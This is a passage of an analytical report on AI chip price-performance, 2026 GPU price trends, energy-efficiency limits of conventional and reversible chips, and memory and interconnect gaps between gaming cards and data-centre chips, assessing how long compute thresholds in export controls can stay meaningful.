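Finally, the studies use peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips rarely reach. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running one large language model on different machines. At 63 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.13 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.06 on a rack of GB300s, so the rack produced about twice as much per dollar. Judged by peak speed, the GB300 is only about a third better value than the GB200, a close relative of the B200. The two comparisons count different costs, since SemiAnalysis includes the cost of owning and running the machines. Even so, a regulator who watches TPP could underestimate how quickly useful work is getting cheaper.

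### Where the gains came from and which can repeat

Smaller transistors were the main source of progress for decades, but they contributed little to the recent jump from Nvidia's H100 to its B200. TSMC makes both chips using versions of the same 4-nanometre process. The B200 holds two processor dies in one package, each about as large as the H100's single die, and much of its extra speed comes from having about twice as much silicon.

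Nvidia could offer that without doubling the price because silicon accounts for only a small part of the price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two dies cost $900, in a chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If TSMC doubled its price for the dies, the increase would be at most 3% of the chip's selling price. The rising cost per transistor therefore slows gains in price-performance less than it first appears to, at least while Nvidia's margins are this high.

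But putting more silicon in a package doesn't make the silicon cheaper. A chip with four dies would need about twice the memory to keep them busy, and would cost about twice as much to make. Buyers would gain only if Nvidia took a smaller margin on each die, and it can't keep doing that for decades.

Packaging has some room for improvement. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of B200 packages pass their final tests. When one fails, the manufacturer loses the dies and memory inside it. These losses add about $1,000 to the cost of each good chip, and eliminating them would be a one-time saving of 16% of the production cost.

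Using shorter numbers has produced large gains. Going from 32 bits to 4 halves their length three times, for a gain of about eightfold. No number can be shorter than one bit, so at most two halvings remain. They would provide another fourfold gain, equal to three and a half years of progress at the recent rate or five at the older one. Developers may get less than that, because a one-bit number can take only two values and some models would lose accuracy.

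If chips could no longer get faster by using shorter numbers, AI developers would notice the slowdown. The official measure, TPP, would keep rising at almost the same rate, because using shorter numbers barely increases a chip's TPP.

Specialised design has also provided gains that are hard to repeat. Designers gave AI chips circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. Once those circuits fill most of a chip's useful area, designers have less area left to convert. They could still build a chip for a single type of model, but its owner would lose the benefit if developers moved to another type.

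Only smaller transistors, or transistors stacked in layers, could in principle deliver repeated doublings until they reach physical limits. The other sources can still add up to many years of progress, but they can't sustain an exponential trend for thirty years by themselves.

Memory may slow the fall in costs before transistors do. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%. If every component except the memory became free, the total component cost would fall by only 37%. A long decline in production costs therefore requires cheaper memory, or AI systems that need less of it for each operation.

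### What happened to prices in 2026

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that first-quarter contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised the price of AI servers by much more than their costs had risen, and some buyers delayed or abandoned new data centres. Epoch AI's price-performance series leaves out these increases because it ends in 2025 and covers only the price of the chip module, not the whole server.

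Rental prices rose too. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 suppliers and customers, found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Many analysts had expected H100 rental prices to fall steeply once Blackwell chips arrived.

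Purchase prices also held up. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that rents out GPUs, found H100s on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July. At the GB300's performance per dollar, an H100 would have cost about $11,000. Buyers paid more partly because they could not get enough of the newer chips.

Advertised rental prices are higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74.

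*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the median advertised rent for GPUs released before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The newest group's listings changed as Blackwell chips came onto the market, so rents for identical hardware did not necessarily rise as much. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, rented for $0.48 an hour.

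The shortage may already be easing. By late November, sellers could not find buyers for all their servers, and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Rents were still up for the year, Phillips (2026) reported on 30 November in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Meanwhile, the price of AI output had plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Using a model can therefore get cheaper in a year when computing power gets more expensive.

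Shortages like this one matter less over decades than they do to this year's buyers. If computing power stayed 38% more expensive forever but price-performance resumed growing at 49% a year, every later milestone would arrive about ten months late. At the older rate, the delay would be about 14 months. A shortage would have to keep getting worse to protect a control for decades.

### The cost of one regulated cluster

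A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, they would cost about $20 million, not counting servers, networking or electricity.

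Computing power that costs $20 million would have to fall a thousandfold in price before a small business or a determined hobbyist with $20,000 to spend could buy it. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, the same computing power will cost $20 million ÷ (1 + g)ᵗ after t years.

| Yearly growth in price-performance | Cost after 10 years | Cost after 20 years | Years until it costs $20,000 |
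|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (recent rate) | $370,000 | $6,900 | 17 |
| 32% (older rate) | $1.2 million | $78,000 | 25 |
| 24.5% (half the recent rate) | $2.2 million | $250,000 | 32 |
| 16% (half the older rate) | $4.5 million | $1 million | 47 |

Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the wait. After 17 years at half the recent rate, the cluster would still cost almost $500,000. Few individuals could afford that, but a company easily could, and even in the slowest case the price would fall to $1 million within twenty years. A slowdown of this size could keep such a cluster out of private homes for a generation, but not out of small firms.

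The H100 is also an expensive way to reach the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 bought 1.4 TPP, or 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. At that rate, 12,000,000 TPP cost about $8.6 million, so buyers who can get a typical mix of current chips are about two years further along the first row of the table than the H100 price implies.

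Someone who needs the computing power only once can rent it. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 760 H100s would cost about $18 million for a year but only $1.5 million for 30 days. But when someone rents, the supplier can check the customer.

### What would reveal a lasting slowdown

A year or two of flat price-performance would be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since price-performance barely moved for 18 months before Blackwell and then roughly doubled in a year. Over two years, annual growth of 49% would multiply it by 2.2 and annual growth of 24.5% by 1.6, and the timing of one new chip could hide that difference. Over four years, it would multiply by 4.9 at the faster rate and 2.4 at the slower one. Analysts would probably need to follow at least two full chip generations to tell a lasting slowdown from a pause.

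They could learn more, and sooner, from production costs. If buyers stopped getting more performance per dollar while the cost of making each unit of TPP kept falling, the likely cause would be a shortage or high margins, and prices could drop quickly once supply caught up. If production costs stopped falling instead, that would be stronger evidence of a lasting slowdown, even though buyers might still see improvement for several years because suppliers were accepting lower margins.

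Production cost per unit of TPP would still not show when a chip has plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory. Analysts would also need the price of HBM per gigabyte and the cost of a fixed piece of AI work on each new machine, using the same model and number format. Nvidia's Rubin chips are an early test. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* notes that they move to a 3-nanometre process and forecasts that capacity to make such advanced chips will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. If Rubin costs less to make per unit of useful work despite more expensive wafers and memory, the decline in costs will have continued for at least one more generation.

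## How far computing is from its physical limits

Hardware can't keep improving forever, because every operation turns some electricity into heat and physics sets a minimum for how much. Whether slower chip progress would keep computing scarce depends partly on how soon chips reach that minimum. If they can improve for decades first, the slowdown may come too late to keep computing scarce.

### Why computing uses energy

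In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information releases heat. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, but once a circuit resets it to 0, only one state is possible. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Resetting the cell therefore lowers its entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

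At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Markov's 2014 review in *Nature*, reports that an experiment confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012.

Real chips use far more energy than this bound requires. An H100 draws 700 watts, so at its full 16-bit speed each operation takes about 0.7 trillionths of a joule. That is 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases more than one bit, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

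The need for reliability explains more of the gap. Random thermal motion can flip a bit, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) if the signal has energy E. Frank calculated in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) that an error rate of about one in 10¹⁷ requires a signal energy of 40 kT, nearly 60 times Landauer's bound. Even that might not be enough for a modern chip. At that error rate, an H100 would make about 150 errors every second if a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switched in each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles per second.

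*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum energy per switch at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (0.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules). It adds that neural networks could run on less because they tolerate some errors.

Wires also use energy. A wire stores energy when its voltage rises, and a conventional chip turns that energy into heat when the voltage falls. Markov found that wires, and the circuits that boost signals along them, used 30% to 60% of a chip's energy. Moving data farther takes more energy. For example, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (thousandths of a trillionth of a joule), but reading a single bit from ordinary memory takes about 5,000.

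### The limit for conventional chips

The most detailed estimate of how far today's technology can go comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. Their model adds the energy that transistors use to the energy that wires use:

E = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The model assumes that each switch charges one wire of average length L. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, meaning the charge each metre holds per volt, and V is the voltage. The model leaves out leakage from idle transistors because it was small.

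| Quantity | Range at the limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 attojoule | 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, for reliability |
| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch at once; real chips need control circuits too |
| Wire capacitance | 20–200 picofarads per metre | 200 today, with at most a tenfold improvement |
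| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nanometres | About 240 today; shrinks with the transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

At the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale), switching takes about 52 attojoules per operation and wiring about 55, for a total of about 107. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times, and their central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 210 attojoules per operation. This is higher than the sum of the midpoints because a high value for either switching or wiring is enough to make the total high.

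To compare this limit with the H100, the paper converts it to 16-bit numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so numbers four times as long need about 16 times the energy. The limit for 16-bit numbers is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, which Ho and colleagues summarise as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. That range covers only one standard deviation, so the true limit has roughly a one-in-three chance of lying outside it.

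Several of the model's assumptions are optimistic. Wire capacitance did not improve noticeably between 2007 and 2022, and the industry's roadmap shows no improvement for 15 more years. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because energy use depends on the square of the voltage, but transistors leak more and switch more slowly at low voltages, and some engineers think about 0.5 volts is the practical minimum. If capacitance stayed at today's level and the voltage fell only to 0.6 volts, with everything else at the middle of its range, the limit would be about 40 times the H100's efficiency instead of 207 times. The model also counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, although fetching data from memory takes far more energy.

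### Later estimates

Researchers have often reused the 200-fold estimate. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) takes its figure for conventional chips from it, as does *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, so neither independently confirms the estimate.

Frank and Edwards (2023) were much more pessimistic in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. They expected the energy efficiency of logic circuits to only double by the end of the industry's roadmap in 2037, and perhaps to improve another fourfold before thermal noise became a problem. Lower voltages might raise the gain available on the roadmap to twelvefold.

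Frank and Edwards started from the circuits that manufacturers plan to build. A working logic gate contains several transistor channels, has to drive the gates and wires connected to it, and uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its transistors alone. On the manufacturers' roadmap, the energy of a typical signal stops falling around 2030, at about 200 attojoules. Ho and colleagues' most pessimistic values for a switch and its wire add up to about 15 attojoules.

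In Ho and colleagues' model, a chip with the 200-attojoule signal and 30 switches per 4-bit operation, the most favourable count, would be about seven times as efficient as an H100. A further fourfold cut in signal energy would make it about 30 times as efficient, still below the 50-fold end of their range.

Better design could make up some of the difference. Frank and Edwards compared two American supercomputers, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022. Operations per joule rose about 40,000-fold between the two, with better devices and better system design each contributing a factor of about 200. Frank has promoted reversible computing, the main proposed way around the limit, since at least 2005. He therefore has a reason to stress how little room conventional chips have left, though the roadmap figures come from the chip industry.

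*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an even tighter limit, with a minimum for CMOS of around 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues among its sources, but their central estimate is 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and much less for a 4-bit one. Nvidia's newest chip already uses less than 100 femtojoules per operation, at least with low-precision numbers.

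That chip, Rubin, draws 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. The figures below are Nvidia's published peak speeds divided by this power, in trillions of operations per joule.

| Length of numbers | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Ho and colleagues' central limit | Improvement left after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 | 1.7 | 290 | 170-fold |
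| 8 bits | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1,200 | 150-fold |
| 4 bits | Not supported | 15 | 4,700 | 310-fold |

A 4-bit operation on Rubin therefore takes about 66 femtojoules. But efficiency at 16 bits has improved by less than a quarter in four years. Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits mainly because it draws more than three times as much power. SemiAnalysis found that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

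### When chips might reach the limit

Improving efficiency 200-fold takes 7.6 doublings. If efficiency doubles every three years from the H100's release in 2022, conventional chips reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2045. The table gives dates for other limits and rates, including the eightfold gain that Frank and Edwards think is left.

| Efficiency doubles every | 8-fold limit | 50-fold limit | 200-fold limit | 1,000-fold limit |
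|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2028 | 2033 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 3 years | 2031 | 2039 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 4 years | 2034 | 2045 | 2053 | 2062 |

The two-year doubling time matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Three years is closer to the 2.7-year doubling time that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs using 32-bit numbers, and to the improvement from Nvidia's H100 to Rubin at 8 bits. At 16 bits, progress since 2022 has been so slow that reaching the central limit at that pace would take a century. That is a poor forecast because Nvidia has chosen to focus on shorter numbers, but few gains from shortening numbers remain.

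Transistors alone are improving more slowly than any of these rates. In June 2026 IBM announced a process that stacks transistors vertically. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip IBM showed in 2021. That is equivalent to efficiency doubling every six and a half years, and the new process will take about five years to reach the market.

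Such dates have slipped before. In 2005 Frank expected the efficiency of conventional logic to level off by 2025 at the latest if progress continued at its historical rate. Progress slowed, and chips still have some way to go. According to the forum essay *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an industry roadmap that had scheduled an 8-nanometre half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) for 2028 later moved it to 2033. Engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so chips will probably approach the limit more and more slowly and come close to it later than the table suggests.

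### What a training run would cost at the limit

Recent frontier models take about 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). At 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, such a run would use 3.4 × 10¹¹ joules, or about 96,000 kilowatt-hours, which is what an average American household uses in nine years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost just under $10,000.

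The next table repeats the calculation for the other estimates of the limit. The last column gives the number of 700-watt chips needed to finish the run in 100 days. All figures assume 16-bit numbers and chips running at full rated speed.

| Efficiency compared with an H100 | Electricity for 10²⁶ operations (kWh) | Cost at 10 cents per kWh | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 million | $2 million | 12,000 |
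| 8 times | 2.5 million | $250,000 | 1,500 |
| 50 times | 390,000 | $39,000 | 230 |
| 207 times | 96,000 | $9,600 | 57 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | $2,000 | 12 |

Actual costs would be higher. GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the rest goes to other equipment and cooling. Including that power would raise the central figure to about $24,000. If the chips also ran at half their rated speed while drawing full power, the cost would be about $48,000, which a small company could easily pay.

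Even today, electricity is a small part of the cost of frontier computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. The 12,000 H100s in the first row would cost about $400 million at their launch price, 200 times as much as the electricity for the run.

A better argument for scarcity is that an energy limit would also make it harder to build faster chips. Frank and Edwards calculated that if chips did about 15 times as much computing per unit of area by 2037, the most the roadmap allows, they would need eight times as much power in the same area. A 700-watt GPU would then draw 5,600 watts and be very difficult to cool. If manufacturers couldn't cool such chips, the chips would have to run more slowly, and buyers would need more of them.

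Hardware could stay expensive even after chips became very efficient, because the most efficient voltages are low, and a chip running at low voltage may need much more silicon to do the same work in the same time. The 57 chips in the table would cost about $2 million if each sold for the H100's launch price, but they might be larger and more expensive. If Frank and Edwards are right about the eightfold limit, the run would need 1,500 chips, or about $50 million at that price, which is too much for most small groups.

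Physical limits could restrict larger runs much more. Even at the central estimate of the limit, electricity would cost about $100 million for 10³⁰ operations and about $10 billion for 10³². Ho and colleagues calculated that all the energy the world used in 2021 could power about 10³⁵ operations. *GATE* sets its ceiling at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming that computers use lower-precision numbers and 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates into space.

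The consequences for compute controls therefore depend on how much compute a dangerous system needs. If it needs 10²⁶ operations, conventional chips can probably become efficient enough for a small company to train it. If it needs 10³² even with the best algorithms, only governments and the largest companies could afford the electricity, and a viable threshold would exist for as long as chips remained conventional. But if it needs 10³² only with current algorithms, and better ones cut the requirement a millionfold, it would then need 10²⁶ operations.

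### Ways past the limit

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and throw away the energy of each signal. It does not cover analogue or optical computing, or chips that calculate inside their memory. Markov warned that proposals for analogue processors often fail to address errors and the difficulty of building large machines.

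Even chips that erase information are far from their physical limit. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, so Landauer's bound would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. At that efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about one kilowatt-hour, or ten cents' worth of electricity. A reliable machine of this kind could not reach that efficiency, because its signals also have to stand out from thermal noise.

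Superconducting chips use materials that lose their electrical resistance when very cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that changes state using about five times the minimum energy physics allows. But it works at −269°C, and the energy needed for refrigeration cancels much of its claimed million-fold advantage over current chips.

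Cooling a chip doesn't lower the total energy needed to meet Landauer's bound. At −269°C, about 4 kelvin, the bound is 72 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from the chip to a warm room, which cancels the saving exactly. Real refrigerators need more. Superconducting chips can still use less energy overall than conventional ones because conventional circuits use far more than the bound requires.

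The start-up Snowcap Compute expects its superconducting chips to deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips, including cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). It planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later. If the technology succeeds, the chips will probably suit large data centres better than homes because they need refrigeration, so they could advance frontier computing without making home computers much more powerful.

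Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so Landauer's bound does not apply to it. Its circuits keep enough information to run each step backwards, and they recover most of the energy in a signal instead of letting it turn into heat. To recover this energy, they have to change voltages gradually, which is called adiabatic switching. Moving a charge Q through a resistance R over a time t loses Q²R/t joules, so taking twice as long halves the loss.

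Frank and Edwards calculated that adiabatic switching could do up to 100 times as much computing with the same power as the best conventional circuits, or up to 400 times as much as conventional circuits at the same voltage. These results are preliminary and don't count the extra circuits that a reversible design needs. Markov doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips, because so much of their energy goes into wires.

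The London start-up Vaire has shown that energy recovery works on a small scale. In August 2025, its test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that an adder circuit on the chip was 1.41 times as energy-efficient as it would have been without recovery, which is consistent with the 30% saving.

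Vaire's chip is still a long way from an AI accelerator. The company told eeNews Europe, for *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, that it had concentrated on the part that recycles energy and kept the logic simple. The chip used a 22-nanometre process, many generations behind Nvidia's. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (2026), Peddie described the company as having a small team, seed funding and early chips meant for proving the concept rather than for commercial use.

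Cost is another obstacle. Vaire's Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a reversible chip's speed cuts its power use to a quarter. Two slow chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity, but the owner has to buy both. At the H100's 2023 price, the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500 of electricity over five years. Unless the savings on cooling and power equipment are very large, reversible computing will make sense for most buyers only if chips become much cheaper or electricity becomes much more expensive.

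Vaire believes that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. That is optimistic for a technology at this stage, but conventional chips may not reach their limit until the 2040s, so engineers may have about two decades to make an alternative practical.

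## Whether memory and interconnect keep consumer hardware behind

Chips can probably keep getting more efficient until the 2040s, and some of that improvement will reach gaming graphics cards. But a home user also needs a card with enough memory to hold the model, and that memory must be fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. A large model needs several chips that exchange data quickly. If consumer cards stay behind in memory and interconnect, the lower bound of controllability will rise more slowly than one would expect from price-performance alone.

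### Why raw speed misleads

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token the chip multiplies its current data by the model's weights, which are too large to keep on the processor, so the chip has to read them from memory again every time. Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the chip needs to read only those active weights. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

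tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

A model with 32 billion parameters (weights), stored at just over half a byte each, occupies about 17 gigabytes (GB). An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second and must read every weight to produce each token, so it can generate at most about 195 tokens a second for one user. Each parameter needs roughly two operations per token, and at the H100's rated 16-bit speed its arithmetic circuits could handle 15,000 tokens a second, so they are idle about 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth could double the speed at which this user receives text, but doubling its arithmetic speed would make no difference.

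When reading the user's prompt, by contrast, the chip can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it once. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI hardware platforms. It treats reading the prompt as limited by arithmetic and producing new tokens as limited by memory bandwidth, and reports that Nvidia's GPUs tend to draw only 45% to 60% of their maximum power while producing tokens.

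### High-bandwidth memory and who gets it

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between processor and memory multiplied by the speed of each line. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 512 lines that each carry 28 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.8 TB a second. Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip has 8,192 lines, each less than a third as fast, which together carry 8 TB a second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for thousands of lines, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can have that many because its stacks sit beside the processor on a shared base.

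Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in 2025. Bandwidth often limits how many tokens AI companies can sell, so they will pay far more for it than gamers will. NVIDIA (2026) describes HBM as the fastest, most expensive and most contested memory in an AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB a second, equal to that of 39 million RTX 5090s. This total has grown about fourfold a year. The estimate covers the five largest chip designers and may include some chips that were never installed.

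Gaming cards could use HBM. AMD's Radeon VII, a gaming card released in 2019, had 16 GB of it. But a maker of gaming cards would now have to outbid AI companies for it.

Some AI chips avoid HBM by keeping the model's weights in on-chip memory, which is extremely fast but small. Golden and colleagues calculated that running one 70-billion-parameter model takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the design. Groq's chips, which use only on-chip memory, were up to 300 times as fast as an H100 at individual operations, but they lost much of that advantage once many of them had to exchange data. A buyer who avoids HBM this way therefore needs better links between chips.

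### A gaming card beside a data-centre chip

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the B200's memory and arithmetic speed. The other technical figures in the table are Nvidia's. The gaming card's price is from 2025, before memory became so expensive.

| | RTX 5090 | B200 | B200 ÷ RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Under $2,500 | $30,000–$40,000 | At least 12 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 1,700 trillion | 9,000 trillion | 5 |
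| Memory | 32 GB | 180 GB | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 4.5 |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 0.13 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 14 |

Per dollar, the gaming card has more than twice the arithmetic throughput, memory and memory bandwidth of the B200, and it would still be slightly ahead at twice the price. Its disadvantage is that each card has only 32 GB of memory and the connections between cards are slow.

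Slow connections are a minor problem for one person who wants to run a large model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At just over half a byte each, all the parameters together take up about 360 GB, or the memory of twelve gaming cards. Each card can hold a few of the model's layers and pass a small intermediate result to the next card, and even an ordinary computer slot can transfer that result quickly. This machine could produce at most about 90 tokens a second. The cards would have cost around $30,000 in 2025, which a small business or a wealthy hobbyist could afford.

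The newest data-centre chips are moving further ahead of consumer hardware on memory. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB, according to *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026). A single MI455X could hold all of DeepSeek-R1.

### Where data centres are furthest ahead

A data centre uses its arithmetic circuits more fully by serving many users at once, because a chip can read a weight once and apply it to every user's next token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems gave each user 161 tokens a second when handling five requests at a time, for a total of 804. With 1,536 requests at a time, each user got only 32 tokens a second, but the total rose to almost 49,000.

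Serving so many requests takes a lot of memory, because the chips must also store the running context of every conversation. It takes fast links too, because the work is spread over many chips. In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for both. On the index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a group of 72 linked chips has 1.9 times the capacity of an almost identical chip in a group of eight. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from memory, since the GB300 has 288 GB and the H100 has 80 GB.

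The index models typical agent work, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' tasks vary widely in the memory they need per operation. But measurements on real machines also show large gains. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running DeepSeek-R1 produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. In the most favourable comparison, SemiAnalysis found that chips in a GB300 rack were 65 times as productive as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers.

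These advantages in memory and interconnect matter most for harms that need many AI agents, such as attacking thousands of networks at once. They matter much less when one person wants advice from one copy of a model. They therefore help preserve controls on large-scale use more than controls on access to a dangerous capability.

### Whether memory will keep falling behind

An older analysis of AI hardware, reposted by ALLPCB, found that memory capacity doubled every 4 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Over twenty years, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 400, but memory capacity and bandwidth by only about 30.

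Data-centre chips have recently done better. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth now grows two- to threefold with each generation. From the H100 to the B200 it grew 2.4-fold, about as much as the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. But the delay before memory starts to return requested data has not improved, and it limits how fast even an expensive chip can serve one user.

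Gaming cards have followed the older trend on bandwidth, but their memory capacity has grown more slowly. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025. At that rate, capacity doubles about every ten years. The table shows how long after the RTX 5090's release a gaming card would match today's data-centre chips.

| Chip to match | Bandwidth, at the older trend | Capacity, at the older trend | Capacity, at gaming cards' pace since 2020 |
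|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 years | 5 years | 14 years |
| B200 | 9 years | 10 years | 26 years |

The next generation may not arrive until 2027, according to a headline on HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). If Nvidia keeps adding memory this slowly, home users will have less memory than a B200 for a generation unless they combine several cards.

### How far one gaming card trails the frontier

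Better models can make up for a lack of memory. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single top gaming card with the best models of any kind. The small models were about 6 months behind on one general index, 7 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months behind in users' ratings. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the gap in practical use may be somewhat longer.

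The comparison also assumed short conversations. Epoch AI calculated that a 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters along with 8,000 tokens of context, which take up 6.6 GB. Reasoning models sometimes write 20,000 tokens before they answer, which raises the context to 15 GB and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. An agent that works for hours needs even more context, so a home user's model may be further behind on long tasks than on test questions.

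Most of the progress came from better models rather than better cards. The largest model that fits on the card grew from about 28 billion parameters with the RTX 4090 to 40 billion with the RTX 5090. But at a fixed size of about 32 billion parameters, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 47% in September 2024 to 74% in July 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61% in May 2025, while Meta's Llama 3 8B, released thirteen months earlier, had scored 30%. People can run these better models on cards they already own, so a freeze on new gaming cards would not have prevented the gains.

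Many small models, including DeepSeek's, learn from the outputs of larger ones, so they might improve more slowly if governments stopped frontier development. They could still learn more from existing large models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year because of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition.

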